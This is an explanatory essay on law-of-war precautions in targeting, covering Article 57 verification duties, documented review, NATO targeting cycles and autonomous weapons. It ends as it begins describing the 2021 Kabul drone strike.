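# Documented review and verification as safeguards in autonomous weapons targeting

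## What the law of war requires before an attack

Process-based safeguards in targeting are the checks, reviews, tests and records that armed forces require before deciding to attack. For example, an analyst may check a location against a second source, a lawyer may read the target file, and a pilot may look again before releasing a bomb. These steps cannot guarantee that an attack will hit only lawful targets, but they have legal weight because the law of war (also called the law of armed conflict or international humanitarian law) governs the care taken in an attack as well as the harm it causes. Software now does part of this work. Some programs propose targets to the people who decide, and some weapons find and strike targets that no person has individually selected.

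The central text is Additional Protocol I (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States and Israel have not joined it. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) concludes, with some remaining doubts, that the treaty's main rules on precautions still bind such states as customary law, which arises from what states generally do and accept as binding. The paper finds support in American practice, since a 1976 US Air Force pamphlet states the duty to verify targets in exactly the treaty's words.

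The Protocol defines an "attack" as any act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which prepared the draft treaty, wrote in its commentary on the *Draft additional protocols* (1973) that the term always relates to one specific operation, "limited in space and time". The rules therefore apply to each strike separately, and care taken over one does not excuse a lack of care over another.

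### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The basic rule, distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, while a school qualifies only through what soldiers do with it, and only for as long as they do it. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use.

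To be lawful, an attack on a military objective must also be proportionate. The Protocol prohibits an attack if the expected civilian death, injury and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule accepts that some civilians may die, and it gives no formula for weighing their lives against military advantage. Because both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, the test is what the attacker could expect beforehand. Proportionality also depends on distinction. Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that nobody can assess proportionality until they have verified the target, since the rule applies only to attacks on military objectives.

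Precautions are practical measures for carrying out the other two principles. The Protocol requires "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations and lists specific steps for attacks. Sassòli and Quintin describe some of these steps, such as verifying the target and calling off an unlawful attack, as "quasi-procedural" because they are meant to keep the attacker from violating those principles, whether by mistake or on purpose. Other steps, such as choosing a smaller weapon or giving a warning, reduce the harm from a lawful attack. Some military lawyers go further and treat an orderly decision process as a precaution in itself.

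### The duties in Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions required before an attack. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection such as that given to hospitals, and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking it. They must take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. They must refrain from any attack that they should expect to be disproportionate. Attackers must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. When several objectives offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least.

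At the 1974–1977 diplomatic conference that negotiated the treaty, Switzerland and Austria held that only senior commanders could realistically bear the planners' duties. Sari shows that states have since applied the duties more broadly, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation on the article in 2005. Under the British military manual, the duty applies to anyone with any discretion over how the attack proceeds. This can include anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative.

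Under a separate paragraph of the article, the attacker must call off or interrupt an attack once it is clear that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The paragraph does not limit this duty to a particular rank or office. In 1973, the ICRC explained that it treated those who launch an attack separately because observations made at the planning stage may prove partly wrong and the situation may have changed since. A pilot who sees a red cross on the target's roof cannot justify attacking it by citing headquarters' earlier approval.

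What the law requires depends partly on the meaning of "feasible". Britain and several other states declared that it means "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The United States prefers "practicable" and judges commanders by a standard of reasonableness. Sassòli and Quintin think that "feasible" is a stricter standard than "reasonable", though they concede that state practice can hardly settle which one customary law follows. The British manual lists factors for commanders to consider, including the urgency of the situation, the intelligence on the target, the range and accuracy of the available weapons, the weather, how close civilians are, and the risk to their own troops.

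The last of these factors is the most contested. During the Kosovo campaign of 1999, NATO went to great lengths to avoid losing pilots, and human rights organisations complained that this ruled out low flying that might have helped crews identify their targets. In one incident, aircrew mistook Kosovo Albanian refugees for a military convoy and bombed them. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal concluded that flying lower would have improved the chances of avoiding the mistake. Sassòli and Quintin accept that danger to the attacker can make a particular check unfeasible. But they agree with the military lawyer A. P. V. Rogers that a crew should not attack if it cannot safely get close enough to identify the target, civilians may die as a result, and no friendly forces are in immediate danger.

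The precautions required of a state also depend on its resources. Sassòli and Quintin argue that no state has to buy precision weapons, but a state that owns them cannot limit itself to the precautions available to a poorer enemy. The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp goes further on information, arguing that the Protocol requires states to develop the means of gathering it, in proportion to their resources. Experience also changes which precautions are feasible. A failed precaution does not make the past attack unlawful, but it may oblige the attacker to change its practice. After an Eritrean attack missed its planned targets, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission faulted Eritrea for not acting to prevent a recurrence.

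### Conduct and result

The phrase "everything feasible" came out of a dispute over whether attackers should answer for their effort or for its success. A party breaches an obligation of result if it does not bring about the required result. An obligation of conduct requires an effort, so compliance depends on whether the party made that effort, regardless of the outcome.

Sari traces the dispute through the drafts. In 1958 the ICRC proposed requiring planners to make sure that their objectives were military and "duly identified". Critics at a 1971 meeting of government experts found this too heavy a burden for commanders who lacked the information to be certain. The ICRC's 1973 draft offered two versions: attackers either "shall ensure" that objectives are duly identified as military or "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" it. The ICRC said the second left the military command greater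 scope. The United Kingdom chose the second at the conference because it thought "shall ensure" implied an absolute obligation, which it considered unrealistic. Belgium applied the civil law distinction between obligations as to means and obligations as to result, and concluded that precautions were obligations as to means. The delegates settled on feasibility. Sassòli and Quintin consider "feasible" stricter than "reasonable", but it still falls well short of a guarantee.

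In one of Sari's examples, a sensor detects a vehicle that may be a mobile rocket launcher or a lorry. Suppose one crew uses every means it has to identify the vehicle, concludes on good grounds that it is a launcher, and destroys what turns out to be a lorry loaded with pipes. That crew has met its duty to verify, even though it has killed a civilian driver. If another crew fires at the first blurred image and happens to hit a launcher, it has breached the duty without harming any civilian.

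Sassòli and Quintin argue that an attacker who does not do everything feasible to check a target has deliberately put himself in a position where he cannot tell military from civilian objects. They regard verification as "a kind of procedural obligation" that follows from the principle of distinction, and they read the underlying rule as covering negligence as well as intent.

### The four elements of target verification

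Target verification is the duty to confirm that a particular person or object may lawfully be attacked. This is separate from "verification" in engineering, which means testing whether a weapon works as specified. Article 57 does not list the steps for verifying a target. The ICRC told the conference that it had kept the wording flexible so that each state could make the rule more precise for its own forces. Sari finds four elements implied in the rule.

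The attacker must gather information. For the suspected launcher, this may mean making a second pass from another angle, searching for radio traffic, or checking what is nearby, since a building site would make pipes more likely than rockets. According to Sari, the ICRC's 1973 commentary rules out an attack when there is no information about a military objective.

The attacker must then assess how reliable the information is. An image may be hours old or too coarse to distinguish a launch tube from a pipe, or the enemy may have placed a decoy. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual places a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among the feasible precautions. Denmark asks for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of one another.

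Legal characterization applies the law to these facts, and it is the only element that appears expressly in the treaty. A rocket launcher is a military objective by nature, whereas a lorry may become one through its use if it carries rockets to the launcher.

Finally, the attacker has to confirm the individual target, a step Sari calls individuation. By the time an aircraft arrives, the launcher may have driven off and a lorry may have parked in the same clearing, so the attacker has to establish that the vehicle it is about to strike is the one described in the target file.

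This division is Sari's own, and others divide the duty into fewer parts. The Australian lawyer Ian Henderson, for instance, uses only two stages, gathering and assessment. Sari's four elements are useful because a force can do three of them well and still fail at the fourth, and because it can assign each to a different person or machine.

The duty to verify a target applies to each particular object. Rocket launchers are military objectives as a class, but an attacker must still verify that a particular vehicle is one. International judges have reasoned in the same way. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the appeals chamber judged the lawfulness of attacks by who the targets were in specific incidents, not by the character of the zones where the attacks fell. When the tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik,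 it would not accept the claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls without credible intelligence to support it, and it found none.

An attacker must also keep checking a target after first verifying it, because its status can change. In the British manual's example, an enemy headquarters stops being a military objective when the formation that used it deploys elsewhere. The Danish and Norwegian manuals state explicitly that including a target on an approved list does not fulfil the duty to verify. The intelligence must be current enough, and the assessment must continue until the attack. Armed forces spread this work over the stages of a targeting cycle, from review at headquarters to a final identification before firing.

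### How certain an attacker must be

Article 57 sets no level of certainty, and the positions Sari collects differ widely. The ICRC's 1987 commentary is the most demanding, obliging planners to call for additional information even if there is only "slight doubt". Many writers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The United Kingdom gives a target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France requires "reasonable certainty" both when analysts examine the target and before any engagement. The United States asks for an honest and genuine belief held in good faith, and excludes attacks based on "mere speculation".

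The ICRC's formula concerns when to keep looking, while Norway's concerns when one may shoot, so a commander could in principle respect both. But the formulas would lead to different decisions in real cases. If an analyst judges that there is a 60 percent chance the vehicle is a launcher, Norway's standard is met. Calling this reasonable certainty in the French sense would be a stretch, and it is unclear whether a 40 percent chance that the vehicle is a lorry amounts to substantial doubt.

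Sari, following the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, thinks the search for a fixed threshold is misguided because the certainty required should vary with the military advantage at stake and the risk that a misidentification would pose. A commander could then attack a launcher about to fire on a town with less certainty than one parked in a field. This is probably close to how commanders think, but it leaves outsiders with little to judge a decision by afterwards except evidence of how the commander reached it.

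There is more agreement that an attack should be judged on the information reasonably available at the time, not in hindsight. On joining the Protocol in 1998, the United Kingdom declared that commanders must necessarily decide from their assessment of the information reasonably available to them at the relevant time. The appeals chamber in the case of the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić likewise asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed on the information available. But an attacker cannot improve his legal position by choosing not to gather information, because the duty to do everything feasible covers gathering information as well as using it. The committee on the Kosovo bombing accordingly held that a commander must set up an effective system for collecting intelligence and direct his forces to use the available technical means to identify targets.

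### Autonomous weapons and decision support

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, it strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, a stored description such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. It need not contain artificial intelligence. The definition covers mines and some of the automatic guns that defend warships against missiles, but not a missile that merely locks on to a target defined beforehand.

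An AI decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets but does not apply force itself. Project Maven, an American military programme that detects and classifies objects in drone video and satellite images, is a well-known example. Sari writes that, by definition, at least one layer of human decision separates the output of such a system from the use of force. That human decision is only nominal if the operator confirms every suggestion without examining it.

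If a decision-support system labels a vehicle a launcher, an officer can still ask for another image, question the label or decline to attack. An officer who sends an autonomous weapon to hunt for launchers has judged launchers as a class to be lawful targets and may never see the individual vehicle. The weapon compares the vehicle's shape with the target profile after the last human act. The ICRC maintains that machines may carry out technical tasks, but that human commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. Sari argues that nobody can complete the duty to verify when the weapon is activated, because the individual target has not yet been identified.

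## Whether a sound process counts as a precaution

Article 57 requires precautions before an attack but does not tell armed forces how to organise the decision. Geoffrey Corn, an American law professor who once headed the US Army's law of war branch, argues in *War, Law, and the Oft Overlooked Value of Process* (2015) that the process by which a force plans its attacks is itself a precaution. On his view, planning meetings, legal advice and target files bear on whether an attack is lawful, though a commander could read Article 57 as leaving them to internal administration.

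### Corn's argument

Corn treats distinction and what he calls discrimination as the core of the law on hostilities. Discrimination forbids any attack whose effects would be indiscriminate, even on a lawful objective, including any attack that breaks the proportionality rule. He describes precautions as "the critical link" between planning and compliance with these principles. Even a conscientious commander may approve an unlawful attack if the staff work is poor, because what he knows about a target depends on which sources his analysts consulted, and his choice of weapons depends on what his planners offer him.

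In *Precautions to Minimize Civilian Harm are a Fundamental Principle*, a Just Security comment on the Pentagon's law of war manual, Corn writes that good commanders take precautions early so that they face fewer hard proportionality judgments later. They can compare the advantages and disadvantages of a different weapon, angle of attack or time of day, whereas he calls proportionality "highly amorphous". Corn's (2018) *Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities* describes an attack timed to spare civilians. In 1993 the United States fired cruise missiles at the suspected headquarters of Iraqi intelligence between one and two in the morning. Some of the missiles still hit nearby houses and killed people in them.

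Article 57 of the treaty provides that the listed precautions "shall be taken", and Corn reads this as a presumption in favour of taking them, with feasibility as the exception. The Pentagon's manual refers to taking "feasible precautions", which he thinks subtly reverses the order. He concedes that the difference may not matter in practice. But it could matter in an inquiry, because under his reading a planner who skipped a check would have to explain why it was not feasible.

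Corn concludes from this that taking precautions is a general principle and that the duty is wider than the list in Article 57. He would extend it to training, professional development, planning procedures, the use of legal advisers and efforts to hold people accountable.

The treaty only partly supports this last step. The duty of constant care applies to all military operations, which include much more than attacks. But the Protocol covers several of Corn's items in other articles. Article 82, for example, requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary". Australia's Military Legal Service (2024) divides that duty into advice during armed conflict and the training of troops before and during it. If Article 57 already covered legal advice and training, the drafters would hardly have needed a separate article for them. Article 82 also does not require a lawyer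 to approve each strike. Corn writes that states "should" embrace precautions as a core principle, so part of his case is a proposal for reform. His account of why process matters is better supported than his claim that Article 57 already requires all of it.

### Decisions in combat

Many attacks leave very little time for an elaborate process. In remarks published by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021), one speaker contrasts planned targets with "immediate" ones, such as a gunman firing on troops. For immediate targets, a more junior person usually decides, with less information, fewer weapons to choose from and no lawyer or engineer to consult. The speaker still urges armies to explain the law to commanders and to establish processes that help them carry out their precautionary duties.

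Corn shares this concern about time. In large ground operations, armies rely on junior leaders to act on their own initiative within a broad plan, and they cannot send each decision to a headquarters for review. Corn fears that sixteen years of counterinsurgency, in which American commanders often had ample intelligence and time to deliberate, have created a false expectation that all attacks can work this way. He would allow junior leaders a wider margin of error than he would allow a headquarters. He also expects senior commanders to anticipate the decisions their subordinates will face and prepare them.

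Time pressure in combat strengthens the case for a broad view of precautions. A platoon leader under fire may have time for only one look at a building, so most of what an army can do to improve that decision has to happen beforehand, through training, orders and the weapons it supplies.

### Due diligence

A second line of reasoning, based on due diligence, leads to much the same conclusion. In international law, due diligence is a standard of care used to judge whether a state made enough effort to prevent a harm. It became prominent in nineteenth-century disputes over neutrality. In 1872, for instance, arbitrators ordered Britain to compensate the United States because it had not used due diligence to stop the Confederacy from acquiring warships such as the *Alabama* in British ports.

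The International Court of Justice explained how such duties work in a 2007 case that Bosnia brought against Serbia. A state with a duty to prevent genocide must use all means reasonably available and does not breach the duty merely because genocide occurs. But the court added that there is no breach unless genocide takes place. Article 57 is stricter in that respect, since nothing in its wording makes a breach depend on harm.

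Several duties in the law of war fit the due-diligence standard, including constant care, feasible precautions, the legal review of new weapons, and the duty under Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions to "ensure respect" for the law. The effort required rises with the danger to civilians and with the state's means. Much of this effort takes place in peacetime, when a state trains its officers, recruits advisers and decides how many analysts will review targets. The preface to the ICRC's *Decision-Making Process in Military Combat Operations* (2013) reflects this approach, describing the organisation's work to build compliance into military doctrine, education, training and sanctions. Margulies (2025) notes in *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* that some scholars have suggested international law requires a systemic approach of this sort.

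This reading has an advantage over Corn's because it combines several duties and does not require all of them to come from Article 57. Its drawback is that due diligence usually leaves the choice of measures to the state. It can therefore show that a force with no system for checking targets has breached its duties, but seldom that the law required a particular check.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, applies similar reasoning to autonomous weapons and concludes that states may lawfully use them in many situations if they follow steps like those in NATO's targeting doctrine and if people still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. But if Sari is right that nobody can complete the duty to verify before launch, those decisions cannot settle everything in advance.

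### What a written record can do

Armed forces write down their targeting decisions for several reasons. A form with a space for the time of the latest image makes the analyst look up that time. A reviewer who receives the image and the analyst's reasoning can test the conclusion, whereas one who receives only the words "valid military target" has to trust the analyst or redo the analysis.

A record also lets investigators reconstruct what information the attackers had, which is the legal basis for judging them. Outsiders can see a destroyed house and count the dead, but the intelligence behind the strike is usually secret. Corn suggests that this is why critics often judge attacks by their effects.

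Article 57 does not mention records, but the Protocol's articles on commanders deal with reporting and knowledge of breaches. Under Article 87, states must require commanders to prevent breaches by people under their control, suppress them where necessary and report them to the competent authorities. Commanders must also ensure that their troops know their obligations. Under Article 86, a superior may be responsible for a subordinate's breach if he knew of it, or had information that should have led him to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it.

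These articles arguably imply a duty to keep records, since a commander who receives no information about strikes can hardly discover the breaches he must report. But in the *Čelebići* case, which concerned crimes in a Bosnian prison camp, the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2001 that a superior is not criminally liable merely for neglecting to acquire information. On that reasoning, a court could not convict a commander simply because his headquarters kept no files. The state might still have failed to make its commanders carry out their duties under Article 87.

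The duty to investigate is also limited. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people accused of grave breaches, the most serious violations. The Protocol adds to these breaches wilful attacks on civilians and certain indiscriminate attacks launched in the knowledge that they will cause excessive harm. The ICRC's study of customary law (2005) holds more broadly that states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their own forces. An honest mistake is not a war crime, so civilian deaths do not automatically trigger these duties. But in practice, nobody can tell an honest mistake from a crime without first finding out how the strike happened.

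Some national rules go further. A 2016 US executive order called for incidents involving civilian casualties to be reviewed or investigated, using information from outside organisations as well as the military's own. In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required an independent investigation after such strikes.

None of this means that every attack needs a written record. A soldier returning fire has no time to write one. But a headquarters that spends weeks preparing a target produces documents anyway and can easily keep them. If it keeps none, it will struggle to show that it did everything feasible.

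### Compliance on paper

A staff can complete every step of a procedure and still break the law. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, studied targeting through military courses and exercises and through conversations with more than fifty practitioners. She points out that NATO's targeting doctrine "requires judgment in application". For example, planners forecast the unintended harm from a strike in a collateral damage estimate. The estimate is "not a certainty", and the commander must still decide whether the expected harm would be excessive.

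Suppose a headquarters allows a commander to approve any strike estimated to kill up to five civilians. A strike on a single parked military lorry, estimated to kill four, would satisfy the procedure but would probably be disproportionate. Ekelhof also quotes a warning in US Air Force doctrine that staff absorbed in the daily routine can lapse into "blind target servicing".

This is a good reason not to treat a completed procedure as proof that an attack was lawful, but a weaker reason to doubt that procedures are precautions. Corn claims that planning connects a commander to the legal rules. That connection can be useful even if it sometimes fails. Ekelhof herself warns that forces which skip vetting, where they check whether the intelligence on a target is correct, risk attacking the wrong targets and violating the law. In the case of the lorry, the headquarters could improve its procedure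 by making the commander write down why four deaths would not be excessive. He would then have to address the legal question directly, though he could still answer it badly.

Units can also avoid a procedure altogether. Ekelhof notes that strikes in self-defence do not go through the full targeting process because there is less time for planning. Margulies describes how American units claimed self-defence to bypass the procedures for deliberate strikes. His sources include a *New York Times* investigation of Talon Anvil, a special operations unit in the war against Islamic State. Headquarters might notice this if it recorded the stated basis for each strike and someone checked the totals. But Margulies also cites work by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that the US military lacked structures for monitoring trends in civilian harm.

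Another worry is that paperwork protects people who made a bad decision. Corn strongly objects to "effects-based condemnation", his term for inferring a violation mainly from dead civilians and ruined buildings. He argues that it punishes commanders whose honest efforts failed and rewards careless ones who were lucky. He says it also gives the enemy a reason to put civilians in danger and leads soldiers to see the law as unrealistic. He therefore welcomes the 2012 appeal judgment in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. The appeals chamber rejected the trial judges' standard, which treated shells landing more than 200 metres from a military objective as evidence of an unlawful attack.

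If effects cannot settle the matter, the main evidence is the attacker's own files, which the attacker writes and controls access to. Corn gives the example of a Baghdad bunker that American aircraft bombed in 1991, killing hundreds of civilians who were sheltering inside. He considers the decision reasonable because the Americans had assessed the bunker as a valid target and its use as a shelter was covert. Human Rights Watch argued that year that the United States knew the building had been a civil defence shelter in an earlier war and should have given a warning. Photographs of the ruins cannot resolve this disagreement, because it is about what the planners knew and what they should have done with that knowledge.

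Corn measures the decision to attack against what a reasonable commander would have concluded in the same situation, rather than accepting the commander's word. He treats the effects of an attack as evidence, but never as conclusive, and he does not excuse commanders who deliberately or recklessly avoided available information. A detailed file can also count against the people who produced it. If an analyst noted children in the courtyard, the officer who approved the strike cannot easily claim that nobody knew about them. A file that contains only signatures gives an investigator no such evidence, and each signatory can say that he relied on the others. Even a good file will not deter anyone unless someone outside the chain of command can read it.

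### The arithmetic of repeated review

Some simple arithmetic shows how much a review can achieve and what limits it. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose analysts propose 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong because the person or object is not a lawful target. If a reviewer catches half of the errors, 50 wrong targets remain. The general formula is:

wrong targets approved = number of proposals × error rate × share of errors missed

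If 10 percent of 1,000 targets are wrong and a reviewer catches half of the errors, 50 wrong targets remain (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5). If a second reviewer catches half of those, 25 remain (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5).

The second result depends on the reviews being independent, meaning that an error the first reviewer misses is no harder than any other for the second to find. The reviews are not independent if both reviewers rely on the same faulty record. An outdated database entry, like the one for the school at Minab in 2026, can look correct to everyone who consults it. If all 50 remaining errors are of this type, the second reviewer may catch none of them. If 30 of the 50 come from the shared record, and the second reviewer misses all of those but catches half of the other 20, then 40 remain.

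| Review of 1,000 proposed targets, 100 of them wrong (invented numbers) | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|
| No review | 100 |
| One review that catches half of the errors | 50 |
| Two independent reviews of equal quality | 25 |
| Two reviews, with 30 of the 50 remaining errors hidden in a shared record | 40 |
| Two reviews that rely entirely on the same faulty record | 50 |

An independent second review therefore needs both a different person and a different source, such as a fresh image to compare with the database. Withholding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has reached their own may also help, because people tend to look less carefully at something a colleague has already approved.

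The formula also assumes that the error rate and the share of errors missed stay constant, however many files arrive and however tired the reviewers are. It gives a mistaken strike on an empty shed the same weight as one on a full apartment block. It ignores changes between approval and attack, such as refugees moving into a building that was a lawful target when it was approved.

Within these limits, the arithmetic can inform an argument about whether a second review is feasible. The first reviewer reads 1,000 files to find 50 errors, or 20 files for each error. The second reads the remaining 950 to find 25, or 38 files for each. A headquarters might reasonably regard reading 38 files as a small amount of work to avoid a mistaken strike. The case for a second review that relies on the same database as the first would be much weaker, since it might take just as much work and find nothing.

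Real forces rarely know these rates. To estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, a force has to find out afterwards whom and what it hit. Ekelhof notes that collateral damage is not always apparent, particularly in air campaigns, and that establishing it may require an assessment on the ground. A force that counts only the mistakes visible from above will probably overestimate the quality of its reviews.

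### Review and the rate of attack

A process can also make a larger number of attacks seem acceptable. Suppose the force in the example introduces software that triples its proposals to 3,000 with the same error rate, and adds a second, independent review to compensate. The force now approves 3,000 × 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 75 wrong targets, up from 50. It makes 50 percent more mistaken attacks, even though each approved target is more likely to be lawful than before and officials can truthfully say they have doubled the number of reviews.

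The outcome is worse if the number of reviewers stays the same, since each file then gets a third of the time. If haste leads each reviewer to miss 70 percent of errors instead of 50, the force approves 147 wrong targets.

A defender of the system could reply that the law judges each attack separately and sets no limit on how many lawful attacks a force may carry out. The defender could add that the larger campaign strikes many more genuine military objectives, which may shorten the war. The first point is correct about the rules on individual attacks, so the rules on distinction and proportionality do not by themselves limit the total number of attacks.

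The duty of constant care offers a partial answer because it covers operations as a whole. When an enemy attack leaves only seconds to decide, a longer check may not be feasible. But a headquarters that runs short of time because it approves more targets than its staff can examine has a weak argument that longer checks were not feasible. This reasoning resembles the rule that an attacker cannot benefit from choosing not to gather information, although no treaty text expressly applies it to the pace of attacks. A headquarters could follow it by approving only as many targets as its staff can properly review. If a proper review takes one hour of staff time and forty hours are available each day, the staff would approve at most forty targets a day, however many the software proposed.

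## How armed forces verify targets, and the Kabul drone strike of 2021

NATO staffs follow a procedure called the joint targeting cycle, which Sari describes using the alliance's 2021 doctrine. Deliberate targeting is for targets that planners know about in advance and can study for days or weeks. Dynamic targeting is for targets that appear too late for such study and need a quick response. The American drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021 was an example of dynamic targeting.

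### One target through the deliberate cycle

Suppose NATO is fighting an enemy who fires rockets from hidden stocks, some of which may be in a warehouse outside a town. The search for such places begins at the political level, when the North Atlantic Council, where all member states sit, approves the sets of targets that planners may work on, such as rocket forces. The joint force commander, who runs the campaign, then issues guidance on what nobody may attack. Planners also identify sensitive targets that need approval from a higher level.

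In the discovery stage, analysts see in satellite images that lorries are arriving at the warehouse, and they record its position. Standards set in advance specify how recent and exact a detection must be, including the largest acceptable error in the location. Nobody has yet determined that the warehouse is a military objective.

During target development, analysts gather what they know about the warehouse in a target folder. They identify, locate and describe it, work out its function, and then assess how much it matters to the enemy. Legal advisers already take part at this stage to help the staff select lawful targets. When the folder meets the required standard, the staff add the warehouse to the Candidate Target List.

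In quality control, reviewers check whether the intelligence in the folder is accurate and current and whether its sources are credible. They might find, for instance, that three separate reports of rockets in the warehouse all came from one informant. Sari considers this stage harder to automate than the search for targets, because assessing a source's credibility usually takes judgment.

Target validation is the formal legal decision. A board at headquarters compares the facts in the folder with the definition of a military objective and with the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may use its weapons. If the warehouse passes, it goes on the Joint Target List. A separate Restricted Target List holds lawful targets with conditions, such as an order to leave a neighbouring bridge intact.

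The warehouse is now eligible for attack, but nobody has ordered an attack. The staff choose which validated targets to nominate for the coming period, rank them, select weapons, estimate the harm to civilians and assess proportionality. The joint force commander then approves the Joint Prioritized Target List, which formally orders the air, land and sea commands to attack the targets on it. Sari treats this approval as a second legal gate, where the commander takes responsibility for all the checking done at lower levels.

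The crew sent to attack the warehouse must still make a positive identification just before firing. NATO's doctrine defines this as recognizing, from observation of the target and with "reasonable certainty", that a particular object in a particular place is a valid military objective. The crew may use their own eyes, a camera or electronic sensors.

### Why no single stage is enough

Sari compares these stages with his four elements of verification and finds that each performs only part of the duty. Validation settles the legal question, but the board examines a folder, possibly weeks before the attack. By the time of the attack, the enemy may have removed the rockets and a family may have moved in. The ICRC likewise holds that instructions issued in advance "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions". In the deliberate cycle, only positive identification completes the duty,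 because it links the folder to the object the crew is about to hit.

A pilot's check of a target depends on sound earlier work. He can confirm that the building below has the right roof and stands beside the right road, but he relies on the target folder to know whether there are rockets inside. Sari cites Ekelhof's warning that a crew may formally establish positive identification from a single source that does not reveal whether the object is a lawful target. In discussing the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog similarly describes verification as a chain of collection, analysis and classification rather than a single decision.

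### No-strike lists and estimates of civilian harm

The commander's guidance also provides the basis for a no-strike list of places that the force must not attack, such as hospitals and places of worship. The staff can add to the list during the campaign, but it may still omit a recently opened clinic. The clinic's absence from the list would not make it a lawful target, because an attacker has to establish that an object is a military objective before attacking it.

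To estimate collateral damage, planners start with a weapon and an aim point and work out how far the blast and fragments would reach. They check which homes, schools or pipelines lie within that distance and how many people are likely to be there at the planned hour. If the result is too high, they change something and estimate again. For example, they might be able to replace a bomb that would damage twelve houses around a warehouse in the afternoon with a smaller one that would damage two, and use it when the street is empty.

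The estimate assumes that the target is correct. It counts bystanders but leaves out anyone the analysts have classified as the enemy. If they mistake an aid worker for a bomber, the estimate does not include his death.

### Dynamic targeting

Some targets may be gone before a validation board can review them. NATO handles such cases through a sequence called find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. If a lorry leaves the warehouse apparently carrying rockets, a drone crew finds it, fixes its position and identity, and tracks it continuously so as not to confuse it with another vehicle. In the "target" step, the staff check the legal position, the rules of engagement and the likely civilian harm, and the officer with target engagement authority decides whether to strike. The crew, the staff and the officer may all be in one room, and they may have only minutes. After a strike,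 the force exploits what it can learn from it and assesses the result.

Sari maintains that the same verification functions remain in this compressed version. The table follows his mapping.

| Element of target verification | Deliberate targeting | Dynamic targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Discovery and target development | Find and fix |
| Assessing its reliability | Quality control | No separate step |
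| Legal characterization | Validation, confirmed by the commander's approval | Target |
| Confirming the individual target | Positive identification before firing | Continuous tracking from the fix step onward |

One place in the table is empty because nothing in his account of the dynamic sequence corresponds to quality control, the stage at which someone other than the analysts who built the case tests their evidence. People in the cell can still question the intelligence, but they must do so while following the target and preparing the strike. According to American joint doctrine of 2018, staff might not describe dynamic targets in the same detail before an attack.

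### What intelligence can establish

Testing the evidence requires some knowledge of how analysts produce it. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, argues in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) that lawyers have written at length about how certain a commander must be, but much less about how to reach that certainty. Voss holds that commanders are obliged to understand the intelligence they receive well enough to question it.

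She recommends that they ask what general concerns there are about that type of intelligence, how accurate the particular item is, whether it has another explanation, and what further intelligence could support or disprove it. An analyst should be able to tell them how certain the assessment is, and why.

Each type of intelligence has its own gaps. A photograph captures one moment and does not show the inside of a building. Drone video covers a longer period but has a narrow field of view, so viewers can miss what happens just outside the frame. Neither shows why people are doing what they do. An intercepted conversation may reveal intentions, but the speaker may be lying or mistaken. Human sources can describe plans, but analysts must judge whether those sources are credible.

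Voss therefore wants analysts to combine sources that fail in different ways. If a blurry image seems to show a military radar, a commander could ask for electronic intelligence from the same coordinates and compare any signal with known radar emissions. This works well for a radar, which emits a signal that a civilian object would not. It is harder to apply to a man driving a car, because an attacker and an innocent driver may behave similarly for most of a day.

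### The strike in Kabul

In late August 2021, American forces were evacuating people from Kabul's airport as the Taliban took control of Afghanistan. On 26 August, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the local branch of Islamic State, attacked one of the airport's gates and killed 13 American service members and more than a hundred civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed the US military command for the Middle East, later said in a briefing that American commanders and the strike cell received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the drone strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some of the intelligence conflicted, but a recurring element was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

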